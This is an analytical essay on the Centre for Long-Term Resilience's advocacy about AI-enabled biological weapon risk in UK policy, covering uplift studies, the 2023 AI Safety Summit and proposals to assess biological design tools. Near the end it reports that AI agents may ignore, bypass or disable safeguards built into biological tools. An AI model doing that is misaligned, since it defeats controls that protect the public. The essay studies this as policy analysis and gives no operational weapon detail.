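# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's case for prioritising AI-enabled biological risk in UK policy

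## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises the UK government on extreme risks, meaning threats that could do great damage worldwide. Between 2023 and 2025 it argued that AI could make biology easier to misuse, and that specialised AI tools for biology were a neglected part of that risk. It wanted the government to build the capacity to assess those tools before regulating them.

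CLTR reached this position through its work on pandemic policy. In 2022 and 2023 it contributed to the UK Biological Security Strategy, the government's plan for dealing with dangerous diseases of any origin. AI was only a small part of that work.

### The organisation, its staff and its money

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) began in about 2019, judging by its 2021 job notice *We are hiring for a Head of Biosecurity Policy*, which looked back on the organisation's "first two years". It was previously called Alpenglow, according to the edit history of its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Angus Mercer founded CLTR and was its chief executive in these years. In June 2021, when it was still hoping to grow to six people, it published its first report, *Future Proof*,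 which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-wrote. CLTR works on biosecurity, AI, and the way governments manage extreme risks in general.

Sophie Rose, an epidemiologist by training, joined the biosecurity programme first. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR)'s *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work* describes her as a former research fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a co-founder of 1Day Sooner, a group that represents volunteers in medical trials. Cassidy Nelson then became head of biosecurity policy. She had worked as a public health doctor in Australia and co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the centre's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy* gives her doctoral thesis topic as the detection of new pandemic pathogens. Richard Moulange brought expertise in machine learning.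 The Federation of American Scientists' *Richard Moulange* lists him as CLTR's senior fellow on AI and biosecurity and a doctoral candidate in biomedical machine learning at Cambridge. James Smith was the first-named author of CLTR's 2024 policy paper on biological tools, which he wrote with Rose, Moulange and Nelson.

Most of CLTR's publicly disclosed funding comes from foundations interested in catastrophic risk. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLTR more than $2.8 million, and the EA Infrastructure Fund had given it $100,000. In its annual report for 2022, CLTR lists a further £1 million or more from a private foundation and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation, whose interests include synthetic biology and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024) records a larger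 grant in August 2024 of £4 million over three years for general support, plus an offer to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under both AI risk and biosecurity.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) describes itself as independent and non-partisan. On its *About* page, CLTR cites effective altruism's focus on "important, neglected and tractable problems" as one source of inspiration, alongside private-sector risk management and the academic study of existential risk. CLTR and its funders therefore start from much the same premise, that governments pay too little attention to rare catastrophes. This is a reason to check CLTR's arguments against evidence from elsewhere, but it doesn't count against the arguments themselves. The Open Philanthropy grant, in any case, came more than a year after the Strategy.

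### The basic concepts

The British government uses "biological security" to mean protection against natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate attacks, whether they affect people, animals, plants or the wider environment. Most of that protection doesn't depend on AI. It consists of disease surveillance, laboratory safety, vaccines, public health capacity and control of dangerous materials, and is usually called conventional biosecurity.

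AI-enabled biological risk is the added chance or severity of harm that comes from someone using AI. Both frontier models and biological tools could contribute to it. A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model, such as those behind the leading chatbots, which can explain a method or help with a plan in ordinary language. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, use "biological tools" to mean narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data. Some predict the structure of a protein, and others design new proteins.

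For both, the dispute is over the amount of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the internet and other existing resources. A chatbot that repeats what is in a textbook provides very little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

Companies make DNA and RNA to order, and benchtop machines let laboratories make their own. Synthesis screening means that the makers check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. It is part of conventional biosecurity, but it matters to the AI debate because a design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into physical material. The underlying problem predates today's AI models. By 2018, researchers had used DNA sequence information to recreate horsepox, an extinct virus.

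### What the Strategy contains

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published on 12 June 2023, uses the horsepox case as one illustration of biological risk. The strategy updates a first version from July 2018 and draws on the experience of COVID-19, whose lifetime cost to the government it puts at £376 billion. It aims to make the UK resilient to "a spectrum of biological threats" by 2030 and a world leader in responsible innovation, which roughly means developing biotechnology with its possible misuse in mind.

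The plan has four pillars: understand, prevent, detect and respond. These contain 15 outcomes, each led by one or more government bodies. The Cabinet Office, for example, leads on a "Biothreats Radar" that collects data on biological threats in one place for ministers and officials. The UK Health Security Agency leads on a national biosurveillance network, and the Ministry of Defence leads on microbial forensics, which traces an outbreak or attack to its source. Other outcomes cover border controls, response plans, vaccine development within 100 days and the clean-up of contaminated sites. The plan's scope is very wide, including antimicrobial resistance, foot-and-mouth disease and invasive plants as well as terrorism and state weapons programmes.

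It is unclear how much new money came with the plan. In the headline summary of the accompanying press release, *Dowden* (Oliver Dowden was then Deputy Prime Minister), the UK Government promised "unprecedented investment of more than £1.5 billion per year". Further down, it described "spending now more than £1.5 billion each year", which reads more like a total for existing programmes. The figure is safest read as what the government said it was spending on biological security as a whole.

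AI appears in the Strategy mainly as an opportunity. The government hoped that the UK's AI and life sciences companies would develop "market leading biosecurity solutions" such as detection systems and vaccines. It listed drug discovery, gene editing and customised medicine among the uses of AI in biology. It also noted that companies built around AI drug discovery had 18 products in clinical trials by October 2022, up from none in 2020. (Oddly, this figure sits in a list under the heading "The Risks".)

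The strategy contains less about AI's dangers. In the paragraph on deliberate misuse, the government attributed the growing risk to online information and the rising number of researchers with the skills for dangerous experiments, without mentioning AI. It came closest to linking AI to misuse in the chapter on prevention, where it said that AI, machine learning and robotics were automating biology and so creating a new "cyberbiosecurity risk". Cyberbiosecurity is mostly about protecting the computers, data and automated equipment on which biology now relies, and the two papers the government cited date from 2018 and 2019, before the public release of ChatGPT. Stolen datasets and hacked laboratory robots are real concerns, but they are different from the risk that a chatbot coaches a novice or a design tool helps an expert improve a pathogen.

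The Strategy includes a case study of a biological tool, AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The case study praises AlphaFold for speeding up drug discovery and research on antibiotic resistance, and mentions that DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity, ethics and other fields before releasing it openly. The government was therefore somewhat aware that releasing this technology, which would later worry CLTR, called for care, but it presented the case as a success for British science.

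The commitment most relevant to misuse concerns DNA synthesis. The government acknowledged that someone could use synthesis to build new pathogens, and said its approach "could include incentivising DNA sequence and customer screening", along with requirements for those who sell or operate benchtop machines. Within days, CLTR and its co-authors pointed out that "could include" is weak wording.

### How CLTR fed into it

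In March 2021 the government announced that it would refresh the 2018 strategy. In February 2022 it sought outside views through the Cabinet Office's *Biological Security Strategy Call for evidence* (2022), which was open to all interested parties until 29 March. The questions covered threats now and in five and ten years, surveillance, laboratory standards, lessons since 2018 and how to monitor progress. One was about whether the UK should have "a single accountable role or body" for biological threats. None was about AI, though respondents could have raised it under emerging threats.

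CLTR took part in this exercise and then in a series of roundtable discussions with the Cabinet Office's biological security team. The evidence for both is a joint statement that CLTR staff wrote with colleagues elsewhere. The statement uses "we" for several organisations, so it doesn't show who attended which meeting or what they proposed.

On 16 February 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) announced another paper, *Building the UK's Resilience to Future Pandemic Threats*. Rose had written it as evidence for a public inquiry, so it was part of CLTR's wider campaign on pandemic preparedness and not a direct submission to the team drafting the Strategy. That month CLTR also argued in a *Financial Times* opinion piece that the Strategy would need an implementation plan.

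The government's press release launching the Strategy quoted Nelson alongside the Chief Scientific Adviser and the head of the UK Health Security Agency. In a comment that did not mention AI, she called the Strategy "much-needed", praised its accountability measures and asked for "sustained resourcing and prioritisation".

### The joint response of June 2023

Later that week, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller assessment in *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, written with three researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Piers Millett of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. They welcomed several commitments that they said "reflect our organisations' respective recommendations".

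The first was central leadership, for which the government had promised a lead minister, a senior official responsible for biosecurity and an external advisory board with an audit function. *Future Proof* had recommended such an audit function in 2021, based on the "three lines of defence" model from risk management, in which one group runs the work, a second oversees the risks and a third checks both independently. Rose and colleagues also approved of the plan to extend surveillance to unknown threats using metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. They welcomed the new Biosecurity Leadership Council, a forum for experts from industry and academia, and regular exercises to test the country's plans.

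The Centre's complaints were mostly about delivery. It wanted specific milestones and measurable targets for every outcome by September 2023, and pointed out that the Cabinet Office had already set these for its 100-day vaccine mission. It doubted whether the £1.5 billion was newly allocated, and asked ministers to sustain funding in proportion to the risk. It found "limited detail" about how the government would develop sound domestic rules for responsible innovation, and suggested that the government formally commit to pursuing regulatory options for synthesis screening, for both companies and benchtop machines. It also asked how officials would find the outside experts on whom many of the outcomes depend, and called for better evidence on measures other than drugs and vaccines, since a new pathogen may spread well before a vaccine is available.

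The paper mentioned AI only once, in a parenthesis in the passage on regulation, which gave "the numerous tools and capabilities being enabled by artificial intelligence" as an example of a fast-changing technology landscape. It did not criticise the government for leaving out AI misuse, and none of its recommendations was specific to AI.

### What CLTR asked for and what it caused

Many others made the same recommendations as CLTR, so the match between those recommendations and the 2023 strategy is weak evidence of CLTR's influence. On central leadership, for example, a parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, called for a dedicated national centre for biosecurity in December 2020, and the government declined. CLTR made a similar proposal in *Future Proof* six months later. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* (Hobson, Sundaram and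 colleagues, 2022) cited both proposals and asked for a coordinating body of its own design. By then the Cabinet Office was already asking whether it needed a single accountable role or body. The arrangement the government adopted in 2023 consisted of a minister, a senior official and a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office, which is less than the new national centre CLTR had wanted.

The strategy's other elements are similarly hard to attribute to CLTR. The four pillars come from the 2018 strategy, which predates CLTR. The call for evidence already included questions on surveillance tools and monitoring progress, a year before CLTR's *Financial Times* piece. The idea of an expert council goes back to evidence that one of the co-authors' organisations gave to a parliamentary inquiry in 2019, though the joint response does not identify the organisation. Learned societies, including the Royal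 Society of Biology (2022), also responded to the call. The external audit function is perhaps the most likely distinctive CLTR contribution, because CLTR had described it in print two years earlier. But external audit is also standard practice in large organisations, and officials could have arrived at it independently.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, makes a stronger claim in its profile *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, which says the Strategy "relied on CLTR's expertise and network". The profile gives no supporting detail on the drafting and was written to recommend CLTR for funding. Nelson's place in the press release is better evidence, but it shows access and good standing more than authorship. A draft or minutes showing that officials changed a commitment after hearing from CLTR would change my reading, but the public evidence shows only that CLTR took part and that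 the Strategy resembles its proposals. I conclude that CLTR was one of several informed groups urging the government in a direction it was already taking, and that it may well have helped with the details.

Any credit CLTR deserves is for conventional biosecurity. In its 2021 job notice, CLTR asked for expertise in pandemics, laboratory accidents, metagenomic sequencing and synthesis screening, but did not mention AI in biology. The earliest biosecurity publication with AI in its title listed in CLTR's *Our Work* (2024) dates from 18 October 2023, four months after the Strategy and two weeks before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit.

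## How AI could help someone develop a biological weapon, and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

CLTR's October 2023 report, *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, by Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose, divides the making of a biological weapon into steps and considers where AI would help. Its argument depends on AI giving an attacker real help, and the evidence for that was thin in 2023. Biological misuse was one of the main subjects of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park that November. CLTR took part, but it is hard to say what difference it made.

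### The risk chain

To carry out a biological attack, someone must make a plan, obtain the right materials, succeed in the laboratory work and find a way to use the result. This sequence is called the risk chain, and failure at any step stops the attack. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose explain that they examined the individual steps to identify more precisely where AI tools, particularly those with specialised life sciences capabilities, might increase the risk of misuse.

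The distinction between planning and design was meant to help governments decide which developers to focus on. Companies that run chatbots can reduce the risk if AI mostly helps with planning, but if it mostly helps with design, the relevant developers may be academics who released a protein model for free and don't know who is using it. A government can't choose between these groups based on a general warning that AI makes biological weapons easier to develop.

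Nelson and Rose also sorted biological tools by what they can do, how mature those capabilities are and which uses carry a high risk of misuse. A tool may have an alarming purpose but barely work, or work very well but have almost no harmful use. Sorting them lets officials watch a few capabilities closely and leave most research alone, which fits Nelson and Rose's aim of reducing the risk "without stifling innovation".

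The report warned that without a calibrated understanding, threats risk "being overstated or, alternatively, not recognised". This was partly a call for measurement, so it is fair to ask whether measurements support CLTR's own premise.

### What one easier step is worth

Sceptics can also use the risk chain, because an attacker who gets AI help with one step still has to complete all the others. Rose made a similar point to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 30 April 2024. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), she says the biological tools of the time could supply "one piece of enabling information" to someone who must still carry out an entire pathway. Piers Millett, who gave evidence beside her, said digital designs were "only one step on the pathway".

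Making several steps easier can raise an attacker's chance of success even if no single tool carries the attacker through. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about one biological tool, takes this argument from a 2020 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (who later joined CLTR). Their result comes from a model that assumes biological events and actors follow a power law, in which a few cases are far larger than all the rest.

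A simpler version of the arithmetic shows why both sides have a point. Let p₁ be the chance that an attacker completes the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second after the first, and so on. The chance of completing all n steps is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an attack requires seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the attacker succeeds about once in 128 attempts. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) If AI raises the chance to 75% on four of the steps, the attacker succeeds about once in 25 attempts, which is five times as often but still rare. A sceptic who says AI doesn't reliably get an attacker through all seven steps and an official who says the risk has risen fivefold would then both be right.

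The effect on P also depends on which steps AI makes easier. Perfect help with a step that people already complete 90% of the time raises P by only about a ninth, whereas perfect help with a step at which 95% of people fail could raise it twentyfold. An AI model that is very good at things the internet already makes easy may therefore add almost nothing, while modest help with the hardest practical work could add a lot. If some other step remains practically impossible for that person, P stays close to zero.

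### The first tests of uplift

Early researchers mostly tested whether AI helped people plan an attack. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, randomly assigned teams to plan one using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts scored the plans. RAND concluded that planning a biological weapon attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran its own study. Rose told the Lords committee that AI "did not appear to be particularly helpful" at the planning stage in either study.

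In an overview of the early RAND exercises, the University of Cambridge notes that the models gave no explicit, detailed instructions for weaponisation but did offer guidance and context on important planning choices. Much of that may have been available online anyway, which is why Rose wanted researchers to ask what someone could do with a model that they couldn't do with the internet alone.

Rose herself guessed that the difference would show up in laboratory work. When an experiment goes wrong for reasons a beginner can't work out, the beginner usually asks a more experienced colleague. Rose suggested that a chatbot might come to fill that role. She said internet forums already do this to some extent, but a chatbot answers live and might look at pictures or readouts of the results. In terms of the formula, she was describing a step where many people fail, so help there would matter much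 more than help with a plan.

She presented this as a guess ("You can envision a world in which..."). She said she would not expect an undergraduate trained in biology to be able to enhance a known pathogen, one of the scenarios the committee was considering. She also thought the understanding of AI risks was "too premature" for regulation, and wanted the government to assess the models repeatedly to track changes in their capabilities.

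Sceptics had a good case at the end of that year. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research on language models and biological tools, found the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature" or weak in method and transparency. It concluded that, on the available literature, neither kind of AI posed an immediate risk. It still called for a clear account of how AI might increase the risk and a rigorous way to test it, which is close to what CLTR wanted.

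All of this concerns models that are two or three years old, and a finding that a 2023 model was poor at something is weak evidence about how a 2026 model would perform.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

RAND researchers have since come to a very different view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". The two RAND publications used different methods, so comparing their conclusions doesn't show how much models improved in between. The earlier team compared people with and without a model, while Brent and McKelvey base their conclusion on examples of what models can do. Such examples can show that a model gives competent guidance, but not how many users would have failed without it, or whether users could get the experiment to work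 in the lab. Brent and McKelvey also want better benchmarks, built around the tasks on which success depends.

AI companies have also changed how they classify their models. According to *Bioweapons*, a wiki-style summary by the EA Crux Project, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, activated its "ASL-3" protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, citing concerns about chemical and biological weapons. These protections are tighter internal security, to prevent theft of the model, and restrictions on its use aimed specifically at weapons development. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its next generation of models to reach its own high-risk classification, meaning that they could give "meaningful counterfactual assistance to novice actors". Counterfactual assistance is help that the novice would not otherwise have had, which is uplift in CLTR's sense.

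These decisions deserve some weight, since restrictions cost a company money and annoy legitimate biologists. But a company can reasonably add safeguards when it merely can't rule out a danger, and OpenAI's announcement was a forecast. We can infer from a classification that the people with the best access to the model were worried enough to act, but we can't derive a number for the risk chain from it.

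The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published late that year, falls somewhere between the views of Brent and McKelvey and those of the sceptics. It reports that preliminary evaluations indicate AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but that the evidence is limited and contested. The help varies by stage of development, as one would expect from the risk chain. Protocols may already be online, but AI can make the information more detailed, more accessible or better suited to the user. The update also highlights cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote researchers. Together with AI, they could spread skills that have historically been a barrier to weapons development. However, laboratory evaluations may not capture how complicated real weapons development is.

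The full 2026 edition followed in February, the work of about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the edition's biological section, describes the preceding year as "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research". That shift is in capability, and a model that is much better at biology isn't necessarily much better at helping a malicious novice complete every step of developing a weapon.

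The risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack, as well as on what AI can help them do. Experts disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a way to convert test results into estimates of risk, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. All three inputs are uncertain, since there have been few biological attacks to learn from.

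CLTR's premise looks considerably stronger than it did in October 2023. RAND researchers, AI companies and a large international panel now support the claim that general-purpose models can help with parts of the risk chain. None of this evidence establishes that the models make a successful attack by a novice likely. That would require proof that they help with the hard practical steps and that no other step would still stop the novice.

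### How biology reached the summit's agenda

Ministers planning the 2023 summit had identified biology as a concern by 4 September, before any of the later evidence was available. That day, the UK government set out its aims for the event and gave "the proliferation of access to information which could undermine biosecurity" as its example of a dangerous capability. Three weeks later, Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in the Guardian article *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* that fears of criminals or terrorists using AI to cause mass destruction would dominate the meeting. British officials were by then touring the world to build support for a joint statement.

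The UK government's guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk in focus. Its first example of misuse is a bad actor whom AI helps with "biological or cyber-attacks". On 25 October the government then published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, in which officials acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the biological threat. They judged the effect of current systems to be "still limited", and said it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for this.

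The first roundtable on 1 November dealt with misuse, including biosecurity. According to its conclusions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), models at the level of GPT-4 already made attacks "slightly easier" for people with less skill, for example by helping them design biological or chemical weapons. This was more confident than the government had been a week earlier, when it said that nobody had yet done the necessary comparison. The summary cites no new evidence, and RAND's comparison, published the following February, found no support for the claim as it applies to planning. The roundtable had better grounds for expecting the risk to grow as models improved.

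### Where specialised tools fitted in

Nelson and Rose had particularly stressed specialised biological tools, which the summit covered only partly. In the discussion paper, officials said they would leave out "powerful narrow AI" such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that the Biological Security Strategy had cited as a British success. Yet they discussed biological design tools in the passage on dual-use science (research that could serve good or harmful ends). They pointed out that frontier models could operate such tools and make them more accessible, and that developers often release the tools openly, which makes safeguards difficult.

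The government's guide to the summit covers frontier AI and "in some cases specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities, partly because general models might use narrow ones as tools. The summit's scope therefore included biological tools mainly where a chatbot might help someone use them, rather than as a risk in their own right.

The summit's outcomes reflected this. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that companies and several governments agreed on state-led testing of the next generation of frontier models before release. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, and the countries present backed the scientific report that Bengio went on to lead. The testing agreement did not cover specialised biological tools. Smith and colleagues at CLTR later argued that such tools would probably need different measures from frontier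 models.

### CLTR's part in the summit

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was working on the summit well before its October report. Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, wrote a post about this work, which CLTR published on 30 August 2023. A TIME profile from shortly before the summit reported that Whittlestone spent much of her time advising UK officials on the technical side of AI policy. She wanted the summit to move countries and companies beyond voluntary promises, towards "meaningful accountability". The official list of attendees, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes CLTR. Whittlestone attended the first day, and CLTR published its reflections on 14 November.

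These records show that CLTR had access and took part, but not that it put biology on the agenda. The October report can't have done so, because the government had named biosecurity as a concern six weeks before the report came out. Private advice over the summer might have contributed, but the public records don't show whether Whittlestone discussed biology with officials or which roundtable she joined.

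The idea could have reached ministers by many other routes. Officials cited the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and researchers including Sandbrink and Soice in the biological part of the discussion paper. They did not cite CLTR, but its report was only a week old by then, so its absence proves little. Sandbrink's paper was about the difference between language models and biological design tools, so even the distinction closest to CLTR's interests had another source. The UK government says it engaged with hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations before the summit. Biosecurity was also a concern abroad, and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies it as an area of common focus in international governance.

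The summit's scope is some evidence that CLTR did not greatly influence this part of the agenda. An agenda that closely followed Nelson and Rose would probably have treated specialised tools as more than a secondary topic. Dated drafts or correspondence with officials could show otherwise.

### The criticism of outside influence

Some critics thought the wrong people had shaped the agenda. Byline Times (2023) complained on 23 October that the government had provided "no explanation" for focusing on biosecurity and cybersecurity, while misinformation, privacy and police use of facial recognition seemed to be lower priorities. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, also published by Byline Times, presents an investigation by The Citizens, a journalism non-profit. The Citizens argued that private interests and effective altruism risked having undue influence on the taskforce,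 the government unit that became the AI Safety Institute. It said that money from the effective altruism movement was "all over" research on the risks of frontier AI.

The article examines Bengio, the researchers David Krueger and Paul Christiano, and the investor Matt Clifford, who represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit. It does not name CLTR, though its argument could easily be extended to CLTR, which has its own funding from effective altruist sources. The article documents jobs, grants and personal connections, but it does not identify a decision about biology that they changed. People who share funders often share assumptions, which is a good reason for a government to consult more widely but does not show whether those assumptions are wrong.

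The science department did not respond to The Citizens' questions about conflicts of interest. In its guide to the summit, the government said it had focused on the harms most likely to arise at the frontier of AI, and that it considered existing domestic and international processes the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and job losses. This answers the complaint about the choice of topics better than the complaint about who influenced the government. The guest list was broader than the critics had feared and included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and one roundtable covered harm to democracy, civil rights and equality. The participants still disagreed about which risks should come first.

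Whittlestone partly agreed with the critics. She had encouraged officials to involve experts in AI ethics, and told TIME that, after years of working mostly on extreme risks, she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She said that inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power were getting too little attention in UK policy.

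## Why CLTR wanted specialised biological tools assessed before they were regulated

In March 2024, four months after the Bletchley summit had left biological tools out of its testing agreement, CLTR published a policy paper on them. Smith and colleagues wanted the government to start work on these tools straight away, but not to regulate them yet. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

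- Biological tools could help someone at several steps in developing a weapon, and the risk is rising quickly.
- The controls that governments and companies have built for frontier models fit these tools badly.
- Nobody yet understands the risks, or the ways of reducing them, well enough to decide what a regulation should cover.
- The government should therefore begin with measures that improve its understanding and that it will probably need later anyway.

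CLTR proposed three such measures. The AI Safety Institute and the science department would regularly assess risks across the whole range of tools by reviewing published research and expert opinion. The Institute and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, would support work on technical safeguards, such as blocking harmful sequences from a tool's output or limiting some functions to approved users. The science department would write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily.

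### Whether the tools could help an attacker

Different tools would help with different parts of the risk chain. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, a companion post to the policy paper, Smith, Rose and colleagues give two examples. A protein design tool could help someone design a more dangerous agent, while a simulation tool could reduce the testing the agent needs. An attacker with few resources might gain most from tools that make a known pathogen cheaper to build, and a well-funded attacker from tools that help design something new.

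Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the research organisation GovAI, points out that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI. He worries mainly about the minority of tools that might let such people make something worse than any known pathogen. He thinks most tools pose little risk, and that novices would struggle to use them at all, because they require programming skill as well as biology. (Smith, Moulange and Nelson commented on his drafts, so his agreement with CLTR is not fully independent.)

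At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found no immediate risk from the tools because the published evidence did not show that they were dangerous. But Halstead had noted that nobody had yet published a risk assessment of biological tools, and he expected much of the work on them to stay unpublished or heavily redacted. If so, a review of the open literature would find little whether or not the tools were dangerous. I take the sceptics' finding as good evidence that CLTR's first premise was unproven in 2024, but only weak evidence that it was false.

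Laboratory work has since strengthened the premise. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation (Zakaria, 2026), describes an experiment in which researchers used generative AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. When the researchers made the viruses, some of them worked. This shows that AI can design a functioning virus, but not that it can design one that spreads between people. Bacteriophages don't infect humans, and researchers can safely test many candidates on a dish of bacteria, which they can't do with a human pandemic virus.

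Progress elsewhere has been less dramatic. In its spring 2026 survey of the field, the Nuclear Threat Initiative found "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools since the previous edition.

### Why controls for frontier models fit badly

A handful of companies make the leading frontier models, but biological tools come from many more university groups and firms, which are also more scattered. Most of the leading biological tools are open source, as Halstead notes, so anyone can download and modify them, and can usually remove any safeguards easily.

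Governments have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, to decide which models deserve attention. This works reasonably well for chatbots, because those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Halstead calls it an open question whether this also works for biological tools.

CLTR's example was AlphaFold-2. Smith and colleagues put its training compute at about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if they used more than 10²³ operations. The comparison is then

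(3 × 10²¹) ÷ 10²³ = 0.03

AlphaFold-2, one of the best-known biological tools, used about 3% of the compute that would have required a report. Halstead found three publicly known models that appeared to exceed the compute threshold (xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica), and suggested that the duty to report might in practice apply to only one.

AlphaFold-2 shows that a tool can lead its field with little compute. Neither CLTR nor Halstead claims that it is dangerous, so it isn't evidence that the order missed a dangerous tool. It learned from protein structures as well as sequences, so the order might not have covered it at any size. A government could lower the compute threshold to 10²¹, but that would cover many harmless tools, because a tool's danger depends heavily on what it does. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends considering the amount and kind of data that go into a tool as well as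 computing power.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that set the reporting threshold. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) found no equivalent biosecurity measure in its place.

AI agents pose a more serious problem for CLTR's second premise. An agent is a general-purpose model that can plan a task and operate other software by itself. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, explains how an agent can choose a suitable biological tool, prepare its inputs and interpret the results for someone who could do none of this alone. It cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already manage the early stages of selecting and running several such tools. Moulange expects this to become normal. In Transformer's *How worried should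 we be about AI biorisk?*, he says that people will send biology questions to agents, which will use a suite of narrow tools and explain the answers in ordinary language.

AI agents make biological tools more worrying because they reduce the skill needed to run them, and that skill has been one of the main barriers to misuse. But agents also weaken CLTR's premise that controls designed for frontier models don't fit these tools. If a novice can only use a design tool through a company's agent, the company can refuse the request, log it or require a human to approve it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests such measures for higher-risk work. They would do little to stop an expert who can run the tool directly, or someone using an agent built on a model that anyone can download. CLTR's premise therefore still holds for skilled attackers, but is weaker than it was for unskilled ones.

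### Why a serious risk should get only voluntary rules

Smith and colleagues favour voluntary commitments from developers of biological tools over immediate regulation, even though the tools might help someone make a weapon. They argue that a regulator would not yet know which tools to cover or what to require of their developers, and that badly aimed rules could obstruct a great deal of useful medical research. They describe the commitments as a first step, to be used while the government looks into other ways of encouraging compliance.

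Halstead agrees that assessment should come first but has much less hope for voluntary measures. Self-regulation needs every developer to follow the same norms, which is harder to achieve among hundreds of research groups than among a few companies. If governments decide that certain safeguards are necessary, he expects them to rely heavily on legal requirements, and he accepts that they may one day have to approve especially risky tools before publication. Even the large AI companies may not keep to voluntary limits. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe company safety frameworks as useful but "vulnerable to competitive pressure".

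Waiting is also risky, because nobody can recall an open-source tool after its release. If the government spends three years learning which tools are dangerous, any dangerous open-source tools released in that time will stay in circulation.

I think CLTR was right that a licensing system would have been premature in 2024, because a government can't sensibly license tools before it knows which ones matter. That argument is weaker against lighter duties, such as requiring developers to notify the government before releasing a tool in a few sensitive categories. Such a duty would need much less prior knowledge and would supply some of the missing information. None of CLTR's three proposals was a duty of this kind. A defender of CLTR could fairly reply that developers might move abroad, or that most of them are there already, so a British law would reach few of them. But the same problem applies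 to British guidelines.

The Frontier Model Forum, citing RAND experiments published in July 2026, says that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. Agents may also help users restore abilities that a developer removed by filtering the training data. These risks are a reason to put safeguards in several places, including the agent itself. CLTR's proposed research would still be needed to find out which safeguards fail.

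### Assessment versus evaluation

CLTR preferred to learn about the tools by reading about them and asking experts, although the AI Safety Institute was already testing frontier models directly. These tests, called evaluations, can be automated sets of questions or red teaming, in which people probe a model to see whether they can get something harmful out of it.

Smith and colleagues doubted that officials could do the same for biological tools in the near term. The tools are too varied for a common test. A test of whether a protein design tool can design new toxins would be useless for a tool that assembles genomes, and each type of tool needs testers with different expertise. Testing only the riskiest tools would be cheaper, but officials didn't know which those were. Compute and developer were poor guides to a tool's risk, and researchers hadn't established which steps in weapon development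 hold attackers back the most.

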